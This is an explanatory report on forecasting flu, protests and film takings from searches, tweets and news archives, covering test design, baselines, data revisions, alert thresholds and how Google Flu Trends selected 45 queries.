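# Forecasting outbreaks, unrest and film takings from searches, social media and news

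## What is forecast, and from which traces

People who fall ill, plan a march or look forward to a film often leave a trace online, in a search or a post, and the companies that run those services keep the records. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have used these records, together with archives of old news, to estimate outcomes before official figures report them or before they happen. Economists tend to call this work nowcasting, public health researchers digital surveillance, and political scientists event forecasting. In each field, researchers take a *signal*, a measured trace such as a weekly count of searches, and look for a rule that turns it into an estimate of some outcome.

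The field's best-known case is flu. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gathers reports from doctors and publishes the level of flu activity one to two weeks late. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, by Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, reports that on 3 March 2008, counts of Google searches indicated that flu in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania had peaked in the eighth week of the year and fallen sharply since. CDC figures later confirmed this. The method became the public service Google Flu Trends.

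In February 2014 EMBERS, an automated system that emailed protest alerts for ten Latin American countries, issued an alert for a violent protest in Caracas on the 18th. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the alert, which was based on an article dated the 17th and mentions supporters due to march to the Interior Ministry the next day. Much of the forecasting consisted of finding a call to march and reading the date correctly.

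Films are a third kind of target. In the week before *Twilight: New Moon* opened in November 2009, Twitter users posted an average of 1,366 messages an hour about it. *Transylmania*, which opened two weeks later, drew fewer than three. *Predicting the Future With Social Media* (Asur and Huberman, 2010) reports that *New Moon* took $142 million in its opening weekend and *Transylmania* $263,941, so the gap was roughly five hundred to one in both tweets and takings. Tweet counts were much less useful for comparing two hits. *Avatar* had only about a tenth fewer tweets than *New Moon* but took little more than half as much.

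### Signals and targets

A search log records what people typed, when, and roughly where. Outside researchers usually see only aggregate figures, through public tools such as Google Trends. Ginsberg and colleagues had access to the logs. They divided each query's weekly count in a place by the total number of searches made there that week, which keeps a general rise in searching from looking like a rise in flu. Wikipedia page views work similarly.

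Blogs and social media posts are public writing, so they contain plans and opinions that search logs lack, as well as jokes and advertising. Forecasters used blogs first, but largely replaced them with the far more numerous posts on Twitter and similar networks. Both are hard to sort by topic. Asur and Huberman had to leave out the film *2012* because they could not separate tweets about it from tweets about the year. Tweets can also be hard to locate. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reported that only about 5% carried coordinates, and those came from smartphone owners, who tended to be better off.

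Unlike the other traces, news archives record events rather than interest in events. Researchers can count the reports or study which kinds of event tend to follow others. Radinsky and Horvitz did the latter in *Mining the Web to Predict Future Events*, using 22 years of stories. For either purpose, software or human coders may first extract *event data* from the text, which are records of who did what to whom, where and when. Large systems combine all of these signals with others. EMBERS, for example, also used exchange rates, food prices and restaurant cancellations.

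Each forecast target has an *outcome record*, the data that the researcher treats as the truth when scoring forecasts. For flu outbreaks in the United States, this is usually the share of doctor visits for *influenza-like illness* (ILI), meaning fever with a cough or sore throat. Film takings are even easier to obtain, since the film industry publishes them in dollars within days.

Unrest has no such official series. For EMBERS, analysts at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compiled a monthly catalogue of protests from newspapers, so a march that no newspaper covered is not counted when forecasts are scored. Someone also has to decide which events count as civil unrest. The definition that Ramakrishnan and colleagues give excludes crimes, such as a gang stopping buses to extort money from their owners, but includes a later demonstration by residents against the government's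 failure to control the gang.

The remaining target is a sudden rise in posts, searches or coverage on some topic. *Predicting the News of Tomorrow Using Patterns in Web Search Queries* (Radinsky, Davidovich and Markovitch, 2008) was an early attempt to predict which terms would be prominent in the next day's news. For this target, the signal and the outcome are closely related, and sometimes they are the same count taken on different days.

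### Nowcast, forecast and lead time

A *nowcast* is an estimate of the present level of something whose official figure has not yet appeared, while a *forecast* is an estimate of something that has not yet happened. The standard example comes from two economists at Google, Choi and Varian, in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*. Searches about cars in the second week of June may help to nowcast June's car sales, which the sales report gives only in July. Using the same searches to estimate July's sales would be a forecast. Choi and Varian left open whether that would work, and expressly did not claim that search data could predict the future.

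Nowcasting uses forecasting methods to measure the present. *Forecasting and nowcasting*, part of Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, uses flu as an example. The modeller predicts a number that describes flu today but that the CDC won't publish for two weeks.

The border between nowcasting and forecasting is not sharp. Flu levels change gradually, so a good estimate of this week's level is also a passable forecast of next week's. In *Using Social Media To Predict the Future*, Phillips, Dowling and colleagues (2017) treat success at nowcasting as an upper bound on success at forecasting, because the distant future should be harder to predict than the present. That seems right for flu, but less convincing for a march with a fixed date, which a forecaster may know about a week ahead, before there is anything to measure.

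*Lead time* is the time between issuing a forecast and either the event or the report of the event. In *Planned Protest Modeling in News and Social Media*, Muthiah, Huang and colleagues show an alert issued on 11 May 2014 for a protest in Caracas on 17 May. If the protest took place that day and a newspaper reported it on the 18th, the lead time was six days to the event and seven to the report. EMBERS used the report date, so an alert issued after the protest but before the newspaper report could still count as a success, even though it was a nowcast by the definition above. Such cases were probably a minority, since the average lead time in the month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues present was nearly nine days, but comparing lead times across studies requires checking which date each study uses.

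### Why a trace may come before the outcome

A forecaster doesn't need to know what causes an event to predict it. In an example that Salganik's textbook borrows from economics, a person deciding whether to pay for a rain dance must know whether dancing causes rain, but a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only an accurate forecast. Still, it matters to a forecaster why a signal appears before the event, because the reason limits how far ahead the signal can be used to forecast.

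Searches often run ahead of official figures only because the figures are slow to appear. A woman with a fever searches for "flu remedies" in the evening, perhaps sees a doctor two days later, and enters the published figures a week or two after that. She was already ill when she searched, so her search supports only a nowcast, an estimate of current flu levels. If the CDC could publish overnight, searches would add little. They are also an imperfect measure of flu, since many people with flu never search and many who search do not have it.

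Traces of people's plans allow forecasts further ahead. Choi and Varian found that searches can lead purchases when buyers start planning well in advance. *Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016) explains this through the psychology of decisions. Before acting, people consult what they remember and then gather new information, and the gathering now leaves a record. The paper's main evidence comes from financial markets, where searches for financial terms tended to rise before share prices fell. The test used imaginary trades on past data, which is weaker evidence than a forecast written down beforehand, but the general point does not depend on this evidence. When a person searches for a film or announces a plan to see it, the trace precedes the act, so a true forecast is possible about as far ahead as people plan.

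Forecasting from people's searches and posts is possible only for what they know. Football fans know when a match will take place, and one study in the review by Phillips and colleagues used their posts to date matches to within eight hours, up to six days in advance. But fans don't know who will win, and an attempt to forecast results at the 2014 World Cup from Twitter did no better than chance in the early matches. A film's opening-weekend takings are more like the date of a match than its result, because although no single filmgoer knows the total, it is made up of plans that filmgoers do know.

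Protest organisers have a reason to announce their plans, while ordinary ticket buyers do not. Muthiah and colleagues argue in their paper on planned protests that protest is burdensome for those who take part and works better when it is large. A large crowd also has to be told the time and place. The researchers investigated 288 protests and found advance communications for 225, or 78%. They classed 49 as spontaneous and could not classify the other 14. Announced protests are the most favourable case for a true forecast because the trace often contains the date.

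The researchers arrived at the 78% by starting with protests that had taken place and looking back for announcements. The figure is therefore an estimate of how many protests a perfect reader of announcements could predict, and it doesn't measure how many announcements came to nothing. It also comes from countries where protest is lawful, and organisers who expect arrest have good reason not to announce their plans.

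Lastly, one event can make another more likely without anyone planning the second or knowing it is coming. Radinsky and Horvitz found links between droughts and later cholera outbreaks in old news. Smithsonian Magazine's *This Computer Program Uses Old Headlines to Predict the Future* recounts their example from Bangladesh, where the *New York Times* reported drought in 1973 and cholera in 1974, then drought again in 1983 and cholera deaths in 1984. An alert could have gone out almost a year ahead. This is a true forecast, made long in advance, but it gives only the odds of an outbreak. Two droughts are thin evidence without knowing how often cholera came in years with no drought. Unrest poses the same difficulty over shorter periods, because a video of police brutality can set off protests across a country, but many similar videos do not.

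In their account of four years of EMBERS, Muthiah and colleagues sort protests by whether the cause and the timing are known. Planned protests have a known cause and a known date. Spontaneous ones have a known cause, such as long-standing anger at corruption, but an unknown date. "Black swan" events, such as the sudden rise of a new armed group, have no known cause or date, and the researchers doubt that anyone can forecast their beginnings. Some protests also recur on a schedule. In Argentina and Chile, the mothers of people who disappeared under the dictatorships gather in the same square on a fixed day of the week, and a forecaster can predict these gatherings from a calendar without any online trace.

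### The terms for judging a forecast

The calendar forecast is an example of a *baseline*, a simple forecast made without the new signal. A related idea is the *base rate*, which is how often an event occurs in the cases under consideration before anyone looks at a signal. *What Can Search Predict?* (Goel, 2009) gives the example of Cold Bay, Alaska, where a forecaster could be right 97% of the time by saying "cloudy" every morning, because the town has only about ten sunny days a year. A signal's value therefore depends on how much it adds to a simple projection from past figures, rather than on its success rate alone.

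The other terms have short definitions.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | An equation that fits past cases and gives an estimate of the outcome from the signal | Takings = *a* + *b* × tweets per hour, with *a* and *b* set to fit 24 films |
| Correlation | How closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no such relation | 0.90 between tweets per hour and takings for the 24 films of Asur and Huberman |
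| R-squared | The share of the variation in the outcome that a regression accounts for, normally from 0 to 1 | 0.80 for the same films |
| Autoregressive model | A model that predicts a series from its own past values | Next week's flu level from the levels of the last two weeks |
| Held-out data | Data that the researcher keeps out of model building and uses only for the test | The last 42 weeks in each region in the flu study by Ginsberg and colleagues |
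| Precision | The share of alerts that an event followed | 0.69 for Ramakrishnan and colleagues: 69 alerts in 100 matched a protest |
| Recall | The share of events that an alert preceded | 0.82 in the same month: 82 protests in 100 had a matching alert |

With a single signal, R-squared is the square of the correlation. For the films, 0.90 squared is 0.81, and the 0.80 is an "adjusted" value, which is reduced slightly for each input to the regression. Neither number gives the likely error in dollars for a particular film. Correlation can also be high because of the season, since any two series that peak every winter will correlate well even if they are unrelated.

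Precision and recall trade off, because a system that issues more alerts will catch more events but also raise more false alarms. In the month just cited, EMBERS had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.45 in Brazil, so it missed no recorded protest, but more than half its alerts matched none. In Paraguay, every alert matched a protest, but about a third of protests had no alert. Which is better depends on the user. Some government analysts wanted high recall and filtered the alerts themselves, while others, who followed one country closely, preferred fewer, more reliable alerts.

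### A short chronology

The first studies date from the mid-2000s, when health researchers counted visits to pages on an American health website and clicks on a search advertisement in Canada, and computer scientists searched blogs for early signs of book sales. In economics, the pioneering work compared search volumes with US unemployment, according to *Google Searches and Suicide Rates in Spain, 2004-2013*. A study of flu searches on Yahoo followed in 2008, and Google Flu Trends opened late that year. Varian and Choi (2009) released the first version of their work on car sales, *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, in April 2009. Goel and fellow researchers at Yahoo studied films, video games and songs later that year, and Asur and Huberman published their Twitter study in 2010. EMBERS began sending alerts in November 2012. A month later, Radinsky, Davidovich and Markovitch (2012)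 described in *Learning to Predict from Textual Data* how they mined 150 years of news for causes and effects. In the mid-2010s, flu researchers started to combine searches with past flu figures, as Yang, Santillana and Kou did in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. By 2023, researchers had published retrospectives on the older lines of work, including Du and Hsieh (2023), *Leveraging Online Search Data as a Source of Marketing Insights*, and Varian (2023), *Nowcasting with Google Trends*. Since then, researchers have increasingly given the news to large language models, which state a probability directly.

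## Setting a fair test before choosing a signal

A forecaster who picks the signal before the test can nearly always find a test that the signal passes. Settling the test before looking at any searches or posts is safer. That means fixing, in order, the outcome record, the date of each forecast, the data a forecaster would have had on that date, the baseline, and a later stretch of data for the test itself. These steps are simple in principle, but published studies have made mistakes at every one, and the resulting error can be as large as the gain they report.

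### Fix the outcome and the date

Official figures change after publication. Clinics send their flu reports late, and the CDC updates its past figures as the reports arrive. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* gives an example from one US region. For the third week of 2015, the CDC first put influenza-like illness (ILI) at 6.2% of doctor visits, then revised the figure to 5.6% a week later and finally to 5.0%.

 

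*Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends* reports that first figures can change by up to 25% in either direction, over as long as 40 weeks. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* reports that they tend to be too low early in the flu season and too high towards its end. A forecaster who trusts them may therefore expect a lower, later peak and then a longer season.

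A researcher therefore has to decide which version of the figures to treat as the truth, and usually chooses the one available on a specific later date. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* used the figures available on 2 March 2018 for five flu seasons, the last of which ended in 2017.

Events need a written definition as well. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which of 306 American hospital regions would become Covid "hotspots". They defined a hotspot as a region where new cases over seven days were at least 25% above the week before, and they excluded regions with fewer than about 30 cases a week, where a few patients could determine whether the region met that threshold. For protests, the definition must also set how close an alert has to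 be to the recorded date and place, as the EMBERS rules did.

A fair test uses only data that were available on the forecast date. England's suicide figures appear about two years late, so in *Estimating suicide occurrence statistics using Google Trends*, Kristoufek, Moat and Preis (2016) built their baseline for each month on the count from 24 months earlier. The previous month's count would have given a more accurate baseline, but it had not yet been published.

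Signals have delays too. In 2020 Google released its data on searches for loss of smell or taste at least a week late, but McDonald and colleagues treated the data as available immediately because the delay is not inherent to search data. This is a reasonable way to test how useful searches could be, though it gives them an advantage over the study's other four signals, whose delays the researchers did count.

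### Use the data as they stood that day

A *vintage* is a data set as it stood on a particular date. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) traces economists' practice of collecting vintages to a US data set that Croushore and Stark introduced in 2001. The paper contrasts real-time tests with the more common "pseudo-real-time" tests, in which the researcher steps through past dates but uses today's version of the figures throughout. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database that lets researchers request the data as of a past date, such as 28 September 2020, and receive what a forecaster would have seen that day.

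McDonald and colleagues tested forecasts on both final figures and vintages, the figures available on each forecast date. Testing on final figures made the forecasts look up to 10% better than they would have been in use and changed the ranking of the signals. Two signals from medical insurance claims, which supposedly measured the same thing, performed about equally on final figures, but one did better on vintages because its early values needed less revision.

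Data revisions can account for a forecasting system's whole advantage in a retrospective test. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes and improves forecasting programs. On US Covid hospital admissions in the 2024/25 season, the system's error was 11% lower than that of the CDC's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many teams. But the ensemble had worked from faulty first figures, while the Google system used corrected ones. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted the forecasts by how much the CDC had later revised the latest figure available when the ensemble made its forecast. The two were level where the revision was 1% or less, but the Google system's error was 31% lower where it was more than 25%. A revised version of the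 system made live forecasts the next season and ranked first for all three diseases, so the flaw was in the test rather than the general approach.

Revised figures can also make a signal look worse than it is. In *Twitter Improves Influenza Forecasting*, Paul, Dredze and Broniatowski (2014) nowcast flu from the CDC's figures for the previous three weeks, with and without an estimate from that week's tweets. Adding tweets cut the error by 29.6% with the figures available at the time, but by only 6.09% with final figures, because the baseline was already more accurate. Tweets plus first-release figures did about as well as final figures alone, which suggests that much of Twitter's value came from making up for errors in early reports. Revised figures can therefore bias a test in either direction, depending on which forecast uses them.

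Sometimes no vintages exist. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* lists the lack of unrevised state figures as a caveat to its results. Anyone starting a new forecast can avoid the problem by saving every download, including those of the signal. Google Trends works from a sample of searches, and Choi and Varian warn that its values vary by a few percent from day to day. Bracher and Funk recommend issuing forecasts live, which is better still because nobody can then use a figure that does not yet exist.

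### Build the baseline

The simplest baseline is a flat line, which carries the latest figure forward. Another is the average for the same week in past years, and a third is an autoregressive model. In the flu study by Paul and colleagues, the average of past years was off by 0.87 to 1.39 percentage points, depending on the season, while the autoregressive model was off by 0.20 to 0.32. A model using only Twitter data was off by 0.33 to 0.48. A researcher could therefore have accurately reported either that tweets beat the baseline easily or that they lost to it every season, depending on which baseline they chose.

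*Mind the Baseline* compared ten types of baseline on forecasts from the Covid and flu forecasting hubs, where many teams submit predictions in a common format. Between 10% and 93% of flu models beat the baseline, depending on its type. Some studies have no simple baseline. In *Mind the Naive Forecast!*, Beck, Dovern and Vogl (2025) criticise machine-learning studies of economic and financial data for comparing complex models mostly with one another.

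The useful baseline for judging a signal is the best simple forecast that a competent person could make without it. McDonald and colleagues predicted Covid cases from the current level and the levels one and two weeks earlier. They then added one signal's readings from the same three times and changed nothing else, so any difference in accuracy came from the addition. They also tried replacing each signal with random noise, which gave essentially no improvement, so it was unlikely that the extra inputs were helping for some purely statistical reason.

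All five signals in that study improved the forecasts overall, but modestly. The best models had about 20% less error than a flat-line forecast, and about 10% less at three weeks ahead. Most of the gains came when cases were level or falling. Only searches for loss of smell or taste helped on average when cases were rising, which is when a warning is most useful.

Researchers often express such gains as a skill score, 100 × (1 − *m*/*b*), where *m* is the model's average error and *b* is the baseline's. A score of 20 means the model's average error is one-fifth lower than the baseline's, and a negative score means the baseline was better. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (2025) uses this formula.

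A plausible reason for a signal to lead the outcome doesn't guarantee a positive score, and neither does extra information. Covid cases ought to rise before hospital admissions, but *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* found that they led only marginally in California and Massachusetts, and that adding them to past admissions did not consistently improve forecasts. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared bets on US measles counts with an autoregressive-type model that used only past counts. The model did better in every month from January to April 2026, although the bettors could see the same counts and the news. The test covered only four months, and few people were trading.

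### Test on later data

The regressions that Choi and Varian used for "predicting the present" are the simplest template for the whole procedure. Their baseline for US sales of vehicles and parts was

sales this month = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × sales last month + *b*₁₂ × sales in the same month last year,

with all sales in logarithms, so that errors are roughly percentages. The second equation adds two Google Trends readings from the first week of the month, one for searches about trucks and SUVs and one for searches about car insurance.

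To test both equations, they fitted them to the months before June 2005 and forecast June. They then refitted them with June's figure to forecast July, and continued this way to mid-2011, so each forecast used coefficients from earlier months only. They repeated the comparison for weekly new claims for US unemployment benefit and for Australian consumer confidence, with a baseline that used only the previous figure.

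| Series | Average error without searches | With searches | Change during the 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and parts sales | 6.34% | 5.66% | 8.86% to 6.96% |
| New unemployment claims | 3.37% | 3.68% | 3.98% to 3.44% |
| Australian consumer confidence | 3.63% | 3.29% | Not given |

Searches improved forecasts of car sales most during the recession. An autoregressive model predicts sales from their recent past, so it is least accurate when they change abruptly. For unemployment claims, the previous week's figure was already close to the best available forecast, and adding searches made the forecasts worse over the whole period.

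Choi and Varian point out that searches did reduce the error in predicting claims around four turning points. But they identified those points by looking at the finished series, and a forecaster in early 2009 did not know that claims were about to peak. Predictions that used searches were also worse than the baseline just after the recession. A forecaster who cannot tell which of these phases is under way has to rely on the result for the whole test period. Judging searches by turning points picked in hindsight is a mild form of a common mistake, choosing test cases because the event occurred.

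The car example has two other weaknesses. Choi and Varian tried several search categories and kept the two that most improved the fit over the full period, which included the months they later used as the test. They also overstate how early an estimate is possible. The searches for June are available in the first week of June, but the equation also needs May's sales, which appear in mid-June, so the earliest possible estimate comes about four weeks before the official figure, rather than the four to six weeks they give.

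Random splits cause more trouble than either. If a researcher assigns weeks to the training and test sets at random, a test week in January will often fall between two training weeks from the same January. A flexible model can then do well by interpolating between them, which is impossible when forecasting next week. Random splits also hide drift, since the training set includes examples from every period. Paul and colleagues kept whole flu seasons together, which is better, but they tested each season with a model fitted to the other two, so their results for 2011–12 depended partly on data from 2013–14.

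Testing many signals against few outcomes can also produce false matches, and splitting the data by time won't prevent this if the researcher keeps returning to the same test data. Kristoufek and colleagues criticise an earlier study of suicides in Japan that examined 20 search terms at 12 time lags with only 77 monthly observations. At the usual 5% significance level, about 12 of those 240 combinations would look meaningful by chance even if none were related to suicide. Kristoufek and colleagues limited themselves to two terms that earlier work had suggested. A researcher without such a guide can choose signals on the oldest data, adjust the model on the middle portion, and test it once on the latest.

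### What searches added for films, games, songs and flu

In *Predicting Consumer Behavior with Web Search* (2010), Goel and four colleagues at Yahoo extended Choi and Varian's comparison from the present to the future. They used search volume to forecast films' opening-weekend takings, video games' first-month sales and songs' positions on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. For each, they compared forecasts based on searches alone, on a baseline of other public data, and on the two together.

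Goel explains in an account of the work that searches alone had predictive value for all three, but that the baselines often did better. Combining searches with the baselines generally gave a modest improvement, though the gain was sometimes large.

How much a signal can improve a forecast depends on how much the baseline leaves unexplained. If public data already explain 90% of the variation in an outcome, a signal can add at most ten percentage points. Before a film opens, its budget and the number of cinemas that will show it are often public, and both reflect what the studio expects. Forecasters can use the original's sales to predict those of a popular game's sequel, and last week's chart position to predict this week's for a song already on the chart. A new game that isn't a sequel has no such sales history, so search data can add more. Goel concludes that the main advantages of search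 data may be that they are cheap, immediate and available for almost any subject.

Flu has an unusually good baseline in the CDC's own recent figures. *The Future is Yesterday* (Goel, 2009) uses the week of 15 to 21 March as an example. Search logs cover that week by 22 March, while the CDC's figures for it take at least another week. Within a few days, however, forecasters have the CDC's figures for the two previous weeks. Those two figures predicted the missing one slightly better than searches did, even though searches and flu levels had a correlation of about 0.95. Combining the two earlier figures with searches was slightly better still.

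The gain was small because flu levels usually change gradually, so two recent figures contain most of what a forecaster needs. The comparison may have understated the value of searches, since Goel's baseline used retrospective figures and would have been less accurate with first-release ones. Goel also expected searches to be more useful in countries where many people are online but disease reporting is poor.

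Choi and Varian broadly accept this assessment, but they consider the gains economically significant. In their successful examples, the gains were mostly between 5% and 20%. Whether a gain of that size is worthwhile depends on what a smaller error saves the user.

### When the event is rare

For outbreaks and riots, the user often wants an alert rather than a number, and most places have neither event in most weeks. Suppose a system covers 10,000 district-weeks and an outbreak begins in 1% of them. Its recall is 80%, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of quiet weeks in which it issues an alert, is 5%.

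| | Outbreak | No outbreak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alert | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alerts are right, a precision of about 14%. Quiet weeks outnumber outbreak weeks 99 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate in those weeks produces most of the alerts. The system is still informative, since an alert raises the chance of an outbreak from 1% to 14%. But its overall accuracy is about 95%, lower than the 99% a forecaster would score by never issuing an alert.

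Catching every outbreak would raise the system's precision to only 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 45%.

Precision also depends on the base rate, so it changes from one setting to another. About 27% of the region-dates in the study by McDonald and colleagues were hotspots. At that base rate, a system with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have a precision of 86%, compared with 94% in a test set of 500 outbreaks and 500 quiet weeks. Precision measured on such a test set applies only where half of all weeks have an outbreak. A test set containing only outbreaks can be used to measure recall but not the false-alarm rate.

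When events are rare, a test also contains few of them. Ten districts followed for a year give 520 district-weeks and, at a 1% base rate, about five outbreaks. A recall of 80% then means predicting four of the five, and one more miss would lower it to 60%.

### Where to set the alert threshold

Most systems produce a probability, and someone must decide how high it has to be to trigger an alert. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss, which is the damage a timely alert would have prevented minus the cost of responding. If the probability of the event is *p*, the average loss is *p* × *M* without an alert and (1 − *p*) × *F* with one. An alert is worthwhile when the first amount is larger, that is, when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*).

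The threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1/6, or about 17%, if it is five times as bad. The next table applies both ratios to the 10,000 district-weeks above, counting each false alarm as one unit. It also includes a stricter setting of the system, with a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Policy | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
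|---|---|---|
| Never issue an alert | 500 | 2,000 |
| Recall 80%, false-alarm rate 5% | 595 | 895 |
| Recall 50%, false-alarm rate 1% | 349 | 1,099 |

The stricter setting is best when a missed event does relatively little harm, and the looser one is then worse than having no system. If a miss does serious harm, the looser setting is best, even though six in seven of its alerts are wrong. A health department that responds to alerts by telephoning a clinic can therefore use a much lower threshold than one that responds by closing schools.

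The formula works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A model trained on equal numbers of outbreaks and quiet weeks will overestimate the chance of an outbreak when outbreaks are rare. If it gives a week a 50% chance, that week's signals are equally likely with or without an outbreak, so at a base rate of 1% the true chance is about 1%. The forecaster has to correct the probabilities for the real base rate and set the threshold before looking at the held-out data, so that the threshold isn't fitted to that data.

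## How Google Flu Trends estimated flu from searches

For each region, Google Flu Trends estimated the percentage of that week's doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness (ILI), a figure the CDC would publish later. It produced this estimate rather than an alert. Google's team used the CDC's figures to build and test its formula, so the limits of those figures also applied to the method.

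### The official figures and their delay

In early 2008, about 1,400 clinics and doctors' practices reported to the CDC each week how many of their patients had ILI. The CDC counted only patients whose fever reached 37.8°C and whose illness had no known cause other than flu, and it weighted the reports by state population. According to the CDC's *Influenza Activity* (2008), 5.7% of visits in the week ending 9 February were for ILI. Outside flu weeks, up to about 2.2% was normal.

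That report came out on Friday 15 February, six days after the week ended. The 5.7% remained the latest figure until the next weekly report, by which time it was almost two weeks old. This is why the delay is usually described as "one to two weeks".

The network has since grown to about 4,000 providers, but the delay is much the same. The CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for the week ending 21 November appeared nine days later, on 30 November. Becker's Hospital Review's *ED flu visits rise in children* describes a longer gap of nearly two months in national reporting during the 2025 federal government shutdown.

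Anyone refitting the method today would also have to allow for a slight change in what the CDC's ILI figures measure. The CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* explains that since the 2021–22 season, patients count as having ILI even if their symptoms have a known cause other than flu. About 83% of emergency departments now send the CDC data, often within 24 hours, so the agency probably needs a search-based estimate less than it did in 2008.

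### Earlier studies of flu searches

Google did not share search data with outsiders, so Eysenbach bought a Google advertisement linked to flu searches in Canada. Its statistics showed that searches came a week before doctor visits, as he reports in *Infodemiology and Infoveillance* (2009). Polgreen, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Internet Searches for Influenza Surveillance*, counted Yahoo searches containing "flu" or "influenza" and found that they predicted rises in positive laboratory tests one to three weeks ahead, and in deaths from pneumonia and flu up to five weeks ahead. Hulth, Rydevik and Linde (2009), in *Web Queries as a Source for Syndromic Surveillance*, used 20 types of query on a Swedish medical website to match two seasons of official figures with an R-squared of about 0.9, measured on the same data they used for fitting.

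These researchers all chose the search terms themselves, whereas the Google team tested every common query against the CDC's figures. According to Friedman (2013), in *Epidemiologists Tackle Influenza with Data*, they did so because Rajan Patel, one of three Google employees who started the project in 2007, thought they might miss some useful terms if they just guessed the likeliest ones.

### The query fraction and the formula

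Ginsberg and colleagues used five years of Google's logs, which contained hundreds of billions of searches. They counted how often people in each state searched for each of the 50 million most common US queries every week, using IP addresses to estimate where the searches came from. They counted each exact wording separately, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" were different queries.

They then divided each count by all the searches made in that place that week, which gave the *query fraction*. If people in a region made 10 million searches in a week and 50,000 of them were flu-related, the flu-related query fraction would be 0.5%. The formula that turns this fraction into an estimate of ILI is

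logit(*P*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × logit(*Q*),

where *P* is the ILI share of doctor visits and *Q* is the flu-related query fraction in the same region and week. The coefficients *b*₀ and *b*₁ come from fitting the formula to past data. The logit of a share is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). For a share of 2%, the odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, and the logit is −3.89. Working in logits guarantees that the estimate falls between 0 and 100%, which a straight line through the raw percentages would not.

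To see how the formula behaves, take the illustrative coefficients *b*₀ = 1.40 and *b*₁ = 1.

| Query fraction *Q* | logit(*Q*) | logit(*P*) | Estimated ILI share *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −5.29 | −3.89 | 2.0% |
| 1.0% | −4.60 | −3.20 | 3.9% |

Doubling the query fraction roughly doubles the odds of an ILI visit, so the ILI share slightly less than doubles. The size of *b*₁ determines how strongly the estimate responds to searches. With *b*₀ adjusted to keep the starting point at 2%, doubling the query fraction would raise the estimate to only 2.8% if *b*₁ were 0.5, and to 5.5% if *b*₁ were 1.5.

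The formula contains no past ILI figures. The team considered time lags but did not use them, so each estimate was a nowcast, based only on searches from the week in question and available about a day later.

### Choosing 45 queries from 50 million

The formula needs a list of queries that count as flu-related. To find them, Ginsberg and colleagues used the CDC's weekly figures for nine regions, such as New England and the Pacific states. Each region had 128 usable weeks between September 2003 and March 2007. The team scored every query as follows:

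1. Fit the formula to 96 of the 128 weeks in one region, using that query's fraction alone as *Q*.
2. Estimate ILI for the other 32 weeks and calculate the correlation between these estimates and the CDC's figures.
3. Repeat this until each quarter of the weeks has served as the test, and do the same in all nine regions, which gives 36 correlations.
4. Apply the Fisher transformation to each correlation and average the 36 results.

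The Fisher transformation replaces a correlation *r* with ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)). It stretches the scale near 1, where the correlations for good queries would otherwise bunch together. An increase in *r* from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.36 to the transformed value, while an increase from 0.50 to 0.55 adds only 0.07.

The team fitted a model for each of 50 million queries in each of nine regions, 450 million models in all, using hundreds of machines. Testing so many candidates against so few weeks of data makes false matches likely, a problem the Japanese suicide study had on a much smaller scale. The nine regions were the main safeguard, because a query that matches one region's figures by luck is unlikely to match all nine. But flu peaks in winter in every region, so the safeguard works poorly against other winter topics, such as high school basketball, which appeared in some of the top 100 queries.

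To decide how many queries to keep, the researchers summed the fractions of the highest-scoring ones and checked how well each total estimated flu levels in weeks outside the fitting data. The top 45 queries gave the best estimates. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

All 45 queries concerned flu or related illnesses and treatments. Eleven were about complications of flu, and these made up more than a third of the group's search volume. Others were about cold and flu remedies, symptoms or antibiotics. The team had deliberately not removed unrelated queries at the start, partly because finding them at the top of the ranking would have shown that the method was invalid. None were among the 45, but 19 of the next 55 queries had nothing to do with flu, and those 19 accounted for over half of that group's volume.

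Google kept the list of queries secret. In CIDRAP News' *Google uses search data to estimate US flu activity* (2008), Lyn Finelli, the head of flu surveillance at the CDC, explains that people might change their searches if they knew the terms. This is a reasonable concern, but secrecy also prevented other researchers from checking whether each query was likely to remain a good sign of flu.

### The final model and its results

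Ginsberg and colleagues added the fractions for the 45 queries to get *Q* for each region and week. They then refitted the formula to all 1,152 points from the nine regions (9 × 128). This gave a single pair of coefficients for the whole country, which the team could also apply to individual states, even though the CDC did not publish state figures.

The researchers had set aside 42 later weeks of data from each region, between March 2007 and May 2008, for the final test. To check the estimates at state level, they obtained figures from Utah's health department.

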